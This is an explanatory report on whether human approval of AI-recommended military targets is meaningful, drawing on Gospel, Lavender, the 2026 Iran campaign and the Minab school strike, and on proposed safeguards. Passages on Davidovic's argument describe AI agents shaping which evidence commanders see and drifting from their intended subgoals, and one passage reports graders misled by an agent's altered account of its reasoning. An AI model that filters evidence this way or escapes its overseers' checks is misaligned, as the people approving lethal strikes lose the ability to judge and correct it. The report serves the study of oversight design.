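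The case is therefore doubtful evidence of algorithm aversion. In the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected the system's output and substituted their own judgment. The earlier CSET report, which has the same lead author, says more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognize the information. A crew that saw the airliner climbing on the display but refused to believe it would need more reason to trust the system, whereas one that misread or never absorbed the numbers would need a clearer display. More trust in Aegis would not have helped a crew that believed it was showing them a diving fighter.

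## Final approval when targets come quickly

The crew of the Vincennes had a few minutes to judge one aircraft, while an officer who approves targets proposed by software may have hundreds to judge in a shift. If 200 recommendations arrive in ten hours and one person reviews them all, each gets at most three minutes on average. The officer has final authority over every recommendation but may not have time to evaluate each one before deciding.

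### What makes an approval a decision

An approval is a decision only if the reviewer could find out that the recommendation is wrong and act on that knowledge. To do this, the reviewer needs enough time, information from outside the recommendation, the competence to interpret that information, and a real option to refuse.

Some targets take much longer to review than others. Checking that the coordinates match the right building might take a minute, while comparing old and new satellite images to see whether the building's use has changed might take half an hour. If 20 of the 200 targets need half an hour each, they fill the whole shift. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of the other 180 would have 21 minutes for each hard case. But this requires knowing in advance which cases are hard, and a school that the records wrongly list as a barracks looks like an easy one.

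Extra time helps little if the reviewer spends it rereading the same evidence. In June 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress for a law requiring a human operator to approve each target with enough time and information for genuine judgment (*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). A bill that three House members introduced in July would go further on information by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That wording could allow a database record that a person wrote ten years ago, even if the software had relied on the same record. A better check would use evidence with a different origin, such as a photograph taken last week.

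Reviewers can only use good evidence as well as their skills allow. For example, a reviewer who can't tell a playground from a parade ground in a satellite image gains little from studying it for ten more minutes.

An officer can also have the authority to refuse a target but be under too much pressure to use it, for example if superiors ask every evening why the target list is so short. The refusal rate gives a rough indication of whether officers can refuse in practice. If the software is 97 percent accurate, about 150 of every 5,000 recommendations would be wrong, so a reviewer who had approved 5,000 in a row would almost certainly have let many errors through.

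### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known allegations that human approval has become a formality come from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and concern two systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel mainly recommends buildings and other structures as targets, such as command posts, rocket launchers and the homes of suspected militants, and an analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation on. Lavender, which recommends people, was described by six Israeli intelligence officers to +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, which shared the testimony with the Guardian. The officers said the database at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men whom the software had linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

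Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the directorate using Gospel produced 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before. By other figures, only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war came from Gospel, or about 18 a day over 11 days. Both accounts can be right if the directorate found many of its targets by other means. By early November 2023, the directorate had identified more than 12,000 targets in the new war, but journalists could not establish how many came from Gospel.

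A review of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington policy organization, found that Gospel's training data included examples of what analysts considered a target but not of what they had rejected, because the military had discarded that material. Software trained this way has little basis for recognizing a building that is not a target, which leaves more of that work to the reviewer.

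One of the six officers said that he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations, handled dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human." According to +972, reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man. That might catch a woman on the list, but it would not reveal that a man had bought a militant's old phone.

The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, and that the database only helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition. The directives do not prove that analysts followed them in the first weeks of the war, and the testimony of six anonymous officers is not enough to establish how the whole force behaved. Both sides agree that the database exists, but the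 20-second reviews remain an allegation, though one made by people who said they had used the system.

The same testimony describes choices commanders made before any name reached a reviewer. Staff checked a sample of Lavender's list and found it 90 percent accurate, and the military then approved its wide use. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. An officer who defended the practice said that in wartime you accept the software's margin of error instead of devoting people and time to a junior militant.

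Later reporting focused more on these accepted levels of error and harm. In December 2024, a New York Times investigation described an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. Under such an order, an officer could spend an hour on a file, correctly identify a junior militant, count 15 civilians in the building and still approve the attack. Slower review would reduce mistaken identities, but it would not change how many deaths commanders were willing to accept. If both accounts are accurate, the people who set those limits bear much of the responsibility for the results.

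### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that Maven and its companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets."

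The word "enabled" doesn't show how many of those targets Maven found and how many it only stored, ranked or matched with weapons. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites such as bases usually come from a list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarize documents for Maven's users.

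A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 30 days is about one every three minutes and 20 seconds. These averages don't measure how long reviewers had for each target, because many people work at once and staff can review fixed targets long before a war. For example, 50 people working one ten-hour shift could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets. The Pentagon has not published how many reviewers there were or how long they spent, so the pace alone cannot show whether they were careful.

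Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets and that mistakes will follow. This is an informed judgment, not a measured result. He also argued that leaders had confused the speed and number of strikes with military success. By July, Admiral Cooper of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November.

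### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

The physical evidence points to the United States. Just Security notes that video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval base next door on the same date, and that experts found missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. No other country in the conflict is known to operate that missile. An NPR review of satellite images, in Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026), suggests that the school was one of several buildings hit in a precision strike on the military complex, which makes a stray missile unlikely.

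*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays CNN's findings, describes how the once-military site changed. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 shows people playing in the yard.

In March, sources briefed on the military's preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the strike's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting from September, says that some American analysts had noticed the change as early as 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database.

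The main databases contained alerts about out-of-date intelligence. Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency," as Cohen recounts in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. 袁 adds that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets. Analysts short of time updated the entries for missile launchers and aircraft first, and some lower-priority entries were ten years old when the war began.

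The Pentagon has still not released its findings, so much of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials. The table groups the main claims by the evidence behind them as of late November 2026.

| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Video, missile fragments, preliminary inquiry | Very well supported, though the Pentagon has published no finding |
| The target record was years out of date | Satellite images, preliminary inquiry | Well supported |
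| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Unnamed sources who spoke to CNN | Reported, with no official confirmation |
| Staff relied on Maven to notice old data | Officials describing the unreleased inquiry | Reported, with no official confirmation |
| Maven recommended the site | A Bloomberg report | Reported, with no official confirmation |
| AI mistook the school for a military building | None made public | Unsupported; officials called an AI targeting error unlikely |

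Accounts of the software's role differ but are mostly compatible. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed analysts for missing the changes in the images or failing to record them. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images if something had seemed odd, but the outdated file gave them little reason to. In September, officials involved in the inquiry cited overreliance on AI as well as bad intelligence. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, 凤凰网 reports. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

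People therefore seem to have made the original error, and others may have stopped looking for such errors because they assumed the software would find them. That would be an omission error caused by automation bias. Bloomberg's claim that Maven recommended the site, reported in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), is compatible with this explanation, because software can rank a target that a person has mislabeled. This explanation differs greatly from the headline of Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), though the article lists old intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts among the causes.

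David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but the decision depended on the accuracy of the file it was based on. Minab is also a poor example of an officer approving targets in seconds, because the base was a fixed site that planners would have selected in advance. Analysts seem to have run out of time earlier, while updating the records. Another hour for final approval would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to look at a recent image.

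More alerts might not have helped either. If the databases attached the same warning to most Iranian sites, a reviewer could not have used it to tell which ones contained a school. And commanders who had bypassed one set of alerts under pressure might have bypassed another from Maven.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though no court has ruled on it.

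### Approving a conclusion that software has shaped

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission is a House body that examines human rights but cannot pass laws. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses: Feldstein, a university researcher, and representatives of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and a governance institute. The list includes nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics fear than of how often reviewers fail.

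In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, Representative Rob Wittman, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, expresses confidence that a human is in the loop during strikes. This does not address the witnesses' doubts, which were about how much human approval achieves rather than whether someone gives it.

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic develops this doubt into an argument that, well before the final approval, AI agents take over judgments that people used to make. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The agents Davidovic discusses use a language model to plan their own steps, call on other tools, remember earlier results and continue until they reach a goal.

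In one of her examples, a commander believes that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks an agent, in ordinary language, to find out which. The agent might find that three cameras recorded a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes and name the most likely truck. With older software, programmers would have had to anticipate the search. Before the commander sees an answer, an agent can decide which sensors to trust, whether to send another drone, when the evidence is good enough and whether to consult a person. It can also use its memory of earlier engagements to interpret what it finds.

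Davidovic starts from the minimum standard that human judgment must be part of the explanation of why an outcome occurred. A force's choice of one target over another depends largely on how the data were gathered and interpreted. If an AI agent did that work, its choices mostly explain the outcome. An officer who then approves the strike causes it in the sense that it would not have happened without the approval, but the officer has reasoned only about material that the agent selected.

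She compares the officer to a prosecutor. In her example, the police report that a suspect was near a murder and owns the right type of gun, but leave out video proof that the suspect was somewhere else. The prosecutor brings the charge, and an innocent person faces trial mainly because the video was left out. Another day with the same file would not change the outcome.

Davidovic also considers whether people could exercise their judgment earlier, by testing the agent, or supervise it while it works. She objects that an agent that rewrites its own subgoals can move too far from what its developers and commander intended. She adds that it makes too many choices for a person to follow in real time, so supervisors would need another AI system to interpret them. She considers a ban unrealistic and proposes, among other measures, harder testing, safeguards that don't rely on a language model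 to interpret them, and limits on how far human judgment can be from the outcome. She accepts that human involvement can reduce the risks of simpler tools, such as object-recognition software.

The argument is strongest when the officer sees only the agent's summary. It proves less about agents in particular than Davidovic suggests, because human staff also decide what a commander sees. At Minab, the analysts' note from 2019 was missing in the same way as the video. The people who approved the strike apparently never saw it, and this happened without an agent hiding it. However, a commander can ask an analyst why a report is missing and hold the analyst responsible, whereas an agent's explanation of its own choices may be unreliable. The standard also allows for degrees. An officer who opens the original images for a sample of targets and rejects some of those targets is part of the explanation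 for what the force strikes.

It is uncertain how soon the argument will apply. Davidovic finds no public evidence that a language-model agent is at the core of Lattice, the defense company Anduril's system for combining battlefield data. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution."

### Whether speed leaves more time for hard cases

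Military officials take the opposite view of speed, arguing that software takes over the searching and leaves people free to think. Stanley describes Maven's tools as a way to "amplify human judgment," and Cooper said in March that AI helps leaders "cut through the noise" and make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react.

Software that gathers material on targets faster can improve or weaken an analyst's review, depending on how many targets commanders demand. Suppose an analyst spends 25 minutes gathering material on each target and 5 minutes judging it, and so completes 20 targets in ten hours. If software cuts the gathering to one minute and headquarters still wants 20 targets, the analyst can spend 29 minutes judging each. If headquarters wants 100, the analyst has 5 minutes for each, as before, and if it wants 200, only 2. The reported pressure for targets before the Iran campaign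 suggests that commanders may use the saved time to get more targets.

Software could also identify the targets that need closer review. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with anomalies sent to a person. Albergotti notes that a simple internet search might have revealed the Minab school. If such a check flagged 5 percent of 13,000 targets, analysts would have 650 to examine. At half an hour each, that would take 325 hours, or about a month of daily ten-hour shifts for one analyst. This is a strong form of the military's case, as long as no flagged target is struck until someone has examined it.

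Analysts could also spend the time they save on questions that have no factual answer. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still divide a coalition or turn a local community against it. Summers believes present forms of oversight cannot last once targeting happens at machine speed, and wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments humans should continue to make.

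Headquarters could already keep records that would help decide between the two accounts. If officials are right, reviewers should spend more time on difficult targets after a unit adopts the software, and they should open the underlying evidence more often. If the critics are right, review time should fall as volume grows, and refusals should become rare even for weak recommendations. An exercise could test this directly by adding known false targets to the queue, including some with convincing but outdated files, and measuring how many of them reviewers catch at 20, 100 and 200 targets a shift. A comparison group would review the same targets without the software.

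Checks after real strikes also matter. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterward, not in whether a human or a machine decides. Politics can interfere with these checks. Cohen reports that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the in-depth review that normally follows a noteworthy strike, although an official said the separate investigation into Minab was meant to replace it.

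Investigators would learn more from a random sample than from a review of famous failures, but the sample would have to be large. If they examined 300 of the 13,000 strikes and found no mistaken targets, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below 1 percent. More than 100 of the strikes could still have been mistaken.

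## Designs that keep the final say and use the software's strengths

Checks after a strike cannot save the people it killed, so researchers and military writers have also proposed changing what officers see and do before they approve a strike. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves, for example by hiding the AI's answer at first, and those that help people understand the system and how reliable it is. Armed forces can also restrict what the software may do and who may approve its output.

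Few of these designs have been tested with military users, and no published trial appears to have compared several of them on the same military task.

| Design | Trials with military users | Other support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person judges before seeing the advice | West Point cadets, with no comparison group | Civilian experiments with mixed results | Time for a full first look |
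| The screen shows tested accuracy for the conditions | Cadets saw a general label about testing, without figures | Civilian experiments with mixed results | A large number of verified tests |
| Explanations lead back to sources | Israeli personnel saw explanations of targeting advice | Civilian experiments; the benefit depends on how easy checking is | Reading time, and sometimes misplaced trust |
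| Several ranked options | Air Force trials, with no published score for the final choices | Route-planning experiments | Reading time |
| A written reason or a second reviewer | None known | Argument | Staff time |
| Delegation within set limits | Long use in air defense, with no controlled comparison | A fact-checking experiment and a simulation | No human decision on the delegated cases |
| Practice without the system | None known | Research on automation in general | Slower work during practice |

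### Judging before seeing the advice

An analyst who has to record a verdict before the software reveals its label cannot copy the label. The order matters because an early figure can anchor later judgments. In an experiment reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated quantities after seeing an anchor figure either before or after the background information. On average, those who saw the anchor first moved 51 percent of the way from it to the true value, and those who saw it later moved 68 percent, so seeing the background information first weakened the anchor's effect but did not remove it. If software estimated 20 fighters in a village that really held 100, the same averages would give an estimate of about 61 from analysts who saw the software's figure first and about 74 from those who saw the evidence first.

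Time pressure makes the advice more influential. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathology experts assess tissue images on their own and then again with an AI's advice. In a statistical model of their final answers, their own first assessment had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had 0.41, compared with 0.50 and 0.48 under time pressure. A first judgment might therefore protect an analyst less in a busy targeting cell than in a quiet one. The weights do not show whether the experts were wrong to follow the AI, whose answer may sometimes have been better.

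Psychologists call techniques that interrupt automatic acceptance "cognitive forcing." Citing earlier studies, *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that they have reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But three such techniques failed in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who disliked effortful thinking. This failure matters because some targeting work also requires an analyst to judge from incomplete evidence whether a person is dangerous.

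The wording of a prompt can matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several techniques on people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. People who examined the AI's assumptions missed errors least often, and people who worked through "what if" questions missed them most often. This was the only statistically significant difference in overreliance between the groups, so a headquarters can't assume that every prompt that slows officers down will help them.

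The closest military test is the West Point airplane experiment, in which participants answered before seeing any advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets changed their first answers in 14 percent of the rounds with advice, compared with 23 percent for civilians. Future officers can evidently work in this order even with only seconds per picture, but the experiment doesn't show that the order improved their decisions, because nobody saw the advice first.

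Most of the added time comes from the first look. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people chose a diagnosis for described symptoms and then heard an AI's recommendation. They took 2.7 seconds on average to make a final decision when the AI agreed and 6.0 seconds when it disagreed. If an analyst disagreed with the software on 20 of 200 targets, those extra seconds would add only about a minute to a ten-hour shift. A one-minute first look at every target would add more than three hours. Using the design on a random tenth of targets would take 20 minutes and still show how analysts judge without help.

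Agreement also carries a risk. In the diagnosis study, participants who kept their first answer were about one point more confident, on a seven-point scale, after the AI agreed than after it disagreed. If an analyst and the software have both misread the same blurred shape, the analyst will probably approve the strike with more confidence than before.

Experienced analysts may welcome a design that asks for their judgment before showing the software's advice, or they may see it as a test. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a study of workers' concern for their image, used this order partly because it made clear to workers that someone was tracking whether they took the advice. An analyst who believes superiors count changed answers might keep a wrong answer to look competent.

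### Showing tested accuracy for the conditions at hand

A single accuracy figure hides how accuracy differs between deserts and towns, or clear skies and fog. A better screen might show that the software correctly identified 79 of 100 vehicles in tests at night in towns, and give the date of those tests. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, researchers similarly told workers that the AI was right 85 percent of the time, might do well on images people find hard, and could miss some that look easy. The last part is the most useful for an analyst because it indicates where to look again.

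The cadets were more willing to follow a well-tested teammate, which suggests that military users would pay attention to such information. But that teammate's advice was no better, so an outdated or exaggerated label could also mislead them. Evidence on confidence scores is also mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* found that informative scores helped people outperform the AI, but the study of automated plans described earlier found that transparency improved accuracy and confidence information did not.

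The design takes the operator a few seconds to use, but testers have to verify many cases. If the software gives 79 correct answers in 100 tests, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 86 percent. Three kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day or night make 18 combinations. Running 100 tests for each would take 1,800 vehicles with confirmed identities, and the accuracy estimates would still be this rough.

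Test results also go out of date, especially for AI agents. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that keeps a memory can behave differently from one week to the next, even without an announced update. They propose giving test evidence an expiry condition and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Once the evidence expires, the screen should show that the software's accuracy is unknown.

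### Explanations that lead back to sources

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Brazilian armed forces in which every recommendation would come with a chain of evidence. An officer could trace a threat estimate back to the radar detections, intercepted signals and intelligence reports behind it. For the site in Minab, such a chain might have shown that the target record was years older than the latest satellite image. The proposal is conceptual, and the team has not tested it with officers.

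Explanations don't reliably stop people from accepting bad advice. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations increased acceptance even when the recommendation was wrong. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An officer can check a link to a dated photograph in seconds, but verifying four paragraphs about enemy habits and terrain may take longer than studying the image, so the officer will be tempted to accept them unchecked.

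Richard and colleagues similarly report that explanations can increase overreliance if they are demanding to read or merely make an answer seem more plausible. They also describe an experiment in which researchers altered an agent's account of its reasoning but left its actions unchanged. AI models that graded the agent then gave up to 90 percent more false positives. People may be harder to fool, but a reviewer should still give more weight to the sources than to the agent's account of them.

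A chain of sources is also limited to what the software used. The analysts' note that the Minab site had changed was reportedly in a separate database, so even a perfect chain of sources from the main database would not have included it. The screen should also list the databases and dates that the software did not search.

The best military evidence for the design remains *Black Box Warfare*, which found that explanations made Israeli personnel less averse to AI advice. That finding does not show that explanations helped them reject wrong recommendations.

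### Several options in place of one

Listing several options lets a commander compare them. For instance, Braga and colleagues' system would propose alternative routes for a convoy and state the advantages and risks of each. The main support for this design is route-planning research by Frame and others, since the Air Force has published no score for its staff's final choices.

Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that letting a machine select the options can narrow what people consider before their review begins. They write that early intelligence and surveillance systems have already shown this, though they give no data. Ranking the options also anchors the commander, who reads the top-ranked one first. A safer list would include waiting as an option and let the commander add a plan before seeing the ranking.

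The options may also rest on different assumptions. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that assigns supply, strike and surveillance planning to separate agents. Each agent produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different timetables and positions for the same forces. In an ordinary headquarters, planners would probably discover the conflict by talking to one another. The writing experiment's result gives some reason to list each plan's assumptions, so that an officer can see, for example, that two plans need the same road at noon.

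An expert of the kind Klein studied has already recognized a workable plan, so the list mainly adds delay. Reading nine more plans at 40 seconds each would take six minutes, which hardly matters for tomorrow's convoy but could be too long for a launcher about to move.

### Written reasons and second reviewers

A headquarters could require a written reason or a second person's agreement before anyone rejects the software's advice, or it could require them before anyone approves a high-risk strike. The two rules have opposite effects. Suppose the software is 97 percent accurate and each officer, as in the earlier example, catches 60 percent of wrong recommendations and rejects 5 percent of right ones. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 recommended strikes if the two officers' errors are independent.

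| Rule | Wrongful strikes that go ahead | Sound strikes refused | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 30 | 0 | 97.0% |
| One officer can refuse | 12 | 48.5 | 93.95% |
| Either of two officers can refuse | 4.8 | 94.6 | 90.1% |
| Two officers must agree to refuse | 19.2 | 2.4 | 97.8% |

Requiring two officers to agree before refusing a strike gives the highest accuracy, higher than the software alone. But it allows four times as many wrongful strikes as letting either officer refuse. With these numbers, letting either officer refuse does less total harm if a wrongful strike is considered more than about 6.4 times as bad as refusing a sound one. A force that gives civilian deaths that much weight should require both officers to approve a strike.

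A second officer's approval of a target is not always an independent judgment. The officer may only glance at the target after seeing that a colleague has approved it, and officers with the same training may miss the same decoy. The second reviewer should therefore judge without seeing the first verdict, although this second review takes about as long as the first. No published study appears to have tested second reviewers in AI-assisted targeting, so how often they catch errors is unknown.

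Requiring written reasons only for refusals can also push officers toward approval, because approving is less work. The officer in the table who reviews alone refuses 66.5 strikes, so a one-minute note for each would take about an hour. Notes on the other 933.5 would take almost 16 hours, so a force would probably require them only for high-risk approvals. The form also needs to allow for experts who notice something before they can explain it, like the nurses who recognized infected babies. "Something looks wrong, take another picture" should be an acceptable reason to delay a strike.

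### Delegation within limits set in advance

Officers would have more time for hard cases if software handled low-risk work without human approval. Braga and colleagues would base an agent's autonomy on the kind of work it does. For administrative tasks, it could search maintenance and financial records and write reports. In a tactical unit, it could only issue alerts and suggestions, and a person would control any action that affected a weapon.

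Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that current methods cannot support broad claims about how agents will behave. If testing methods mature, they may support narrower claims, such as that a force could trust an agent in one role and one setting, with a separate program checking its actions before they take effect. The program might, for example, let an agent reschedule fuel trucks inside a base but block any order that sent one beyond the gate. It could not enforce "avoid unnecessary risk," because that goal is too vague to determine which actions to block.

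The method borrows from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that war is harder to specify. An enemy who learned a military agent's limits would try to push it outside them, a problem carmakers don't usually face.

Some designers would let the AI's limits change during an operation. In the simulation from *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, the AI's authority changes at a rate of 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty. With the starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the rate is 0.18, so authority rises even though the simulated strike could cut hospital communications in a crowded city. Trust has the largest weight, so an officer who trusted the system too much would also give it more authority.

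Trust later collapses in the simulation, and the AI loses its authority. The balance of military advantage over civilian harm is favorable for only 44 percent of the hour-long planning window, so the strike has to wait. A commander might welcome that delay, but the simulation can't show that officers would make better decisions with such a system, because no people took part and the model assumes that military advantage depends partly on the AI's authority.

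### What the Air Force wants from trust

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. According to Richard and colleagues, the program's agents are meant to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (September 2026) reported that the Air Force's plans depend on leaders and operators becoming comfortable with agents, which will require new doctrine, training and permissions. When a panel moderator asked how agents would change the force over five years, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey similarly spoke of creating "high trust human machine teams" (AFA, *AI Autonomy in the Fight*).

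Contractors at the Air and Space Cyber Conference that September went further. In *‘It’s not science fiction’*, Barrett (2026) quotes Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of Epirus, on defending against large numbers of drones with seconds to respond. An airman has to trust that a directed-energy weapon will work before choosing it over scarce interceptor missiles. Hiatt wants people in the loop at first but expects them eventually to start the process and then stay outside it. His company has an interest in that future, and he was discussing defense against incoming drones, which allows far less time than a decision about a building that planners have had on a list for years.

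Trusting a system more is an improvement only if the system is reliable, so new permissions should depend on test results for a particular task, not on how comfortable users feel. The Army's cyber headquarters seems to consider the matter unsettled. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that it was constantly refining human oversight of AI (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

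### Qualifying operators and recertifying units

CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* treats decision-support software more like a weapon or an aircraft than an office program. It recommends that commanders specify when and where their forces may use a system, and that operators in lethal operations pass an exam suited to their role. Units would have to renew their certification regularly. A "responsible AI officer" in each unit would report errors and near misses, much as safety officers already report accidents.

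These recommendations rest on military practice and argument, not on a trial. They seem sensible because a unit's first certification is weak evidence of how it will perform after half its analysts have left and the developers have changed the software. An eight-hour course can teach an operator to use the controls, but a useful examination would mix right and wrong recommendations from the software and score both how many errors the operator caught and how much good advice the operator rejected.

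*Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) describes a proposal from the RAND Corporation, a research organization, to provide the training through short certificates that airmen could accumulate over their careers. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, considers simulations and exercises essential for building operators' trust in uncrewed combat aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Simulations can also give operators the prompt feedback that real strikes seldom provide, which is more important for calibrated reliance than building trust.

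Commanders need some of this training too. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends involving senior decision-makers in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. A general who has seen a tool fail in a test is more likely to ask what conditions a recommendation depends on.

In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) draw attention to "integrators", the people who connect a system's developers with its users. Integrators train the users, pass on their complaints and plan for a shutdown. One historical example in the paper is the Japanese navy's repeated use of the same codeword for Midway in 1942, which helped American codebreakers learn where it would attack. Müller et al. blame the weakness on how people used the code and argue that better training could have prevented it.

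### Learning from overrides

A record of overrides could show a unit when its people improve on the software, but the override rate alone cannot. Suppose two units each receive 1,000 recommendations, 30 of them wrong, and each unit overrides 50. The first unit corrects 25 errors and rejects 25 right recommendations, so 97 percent of its decisions are right, the same as the software alone. The second unit rejects 50 right recommendations and corrects no errors, so 92 percent of its decisions are right. Both units have an override rate of 5 percent, so a commander who looked only at the rate would think they had performed equally well.

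A high approval rate is just as ambiguous. Richard and colleagues note that approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit, so they recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. Braga and colleagues would measure the override rate and how long people take to approve. Very quick approval would be a warning sign, though an analyst who had studied the same site all week might reasonably need only a moment.

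A useful record would contain the person's first judgment, the software's advice and confidence, the final decision, any reason given, and what the target turned out to be. Without the first judgment, nobody can tell whether an analyst who approved a target already agreed with the software or deferred to it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* gives the same reason for asking for the person's judgment first. Investigators also need to check some approvals and refusals at random, because checking only disputed cases would miss errors that the person and the software share. For a refused target, such as a vehicle, this might mean keeping a drone overhead for another hour.

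Records of overrides suit repeated tasks. Müller and colleagues point out that nobody can know what would have happened if a government had decided differently about going to war, so it may never be possible to score an override at that level. Even in decisions about vehicles, analysts will give less honest reasons if their superiors use the log mainly to assign blame. A unit could keep learning reviews separate from discipline and still investigate recklessness.

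### Practicing without the system

People who rarely do a task may lose the skill to check software that does it. Richard and colleagues summarize research showing that more automation usually improves routine performance and lowers workload, but reduces people's awareness of the situation and makes them worse at recovering when the automation fails. Operators who mainly monitor the automation also notice failures later and need time to work out what is happening.

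This research is only indirect evidence of skill loss. An analyst may respond slowly because the software has handled the last three hours, even if the analyst can still identify every vehicle on a fresh image. To measure lost skill, researchers would have to test the same analysts without the software before and after months of use. No published study appears to have done this in a targeting cell.

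Regular practice without the software is a reasonable precaution, because jamming or a cyberattack could disable the system when a unit needs it most. If analysts worked without it for one shift in twenty, they would work somewhat more slowly during those shifts. The shifts would also produce independent human judgments, which a force needs to measure its analysts' performance and to train software to decide which cases to pass to them. During a war, a headquarters could have analysts practice on old cases and leave live targets to those using the full system.

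### Judgment in the design or at the decision

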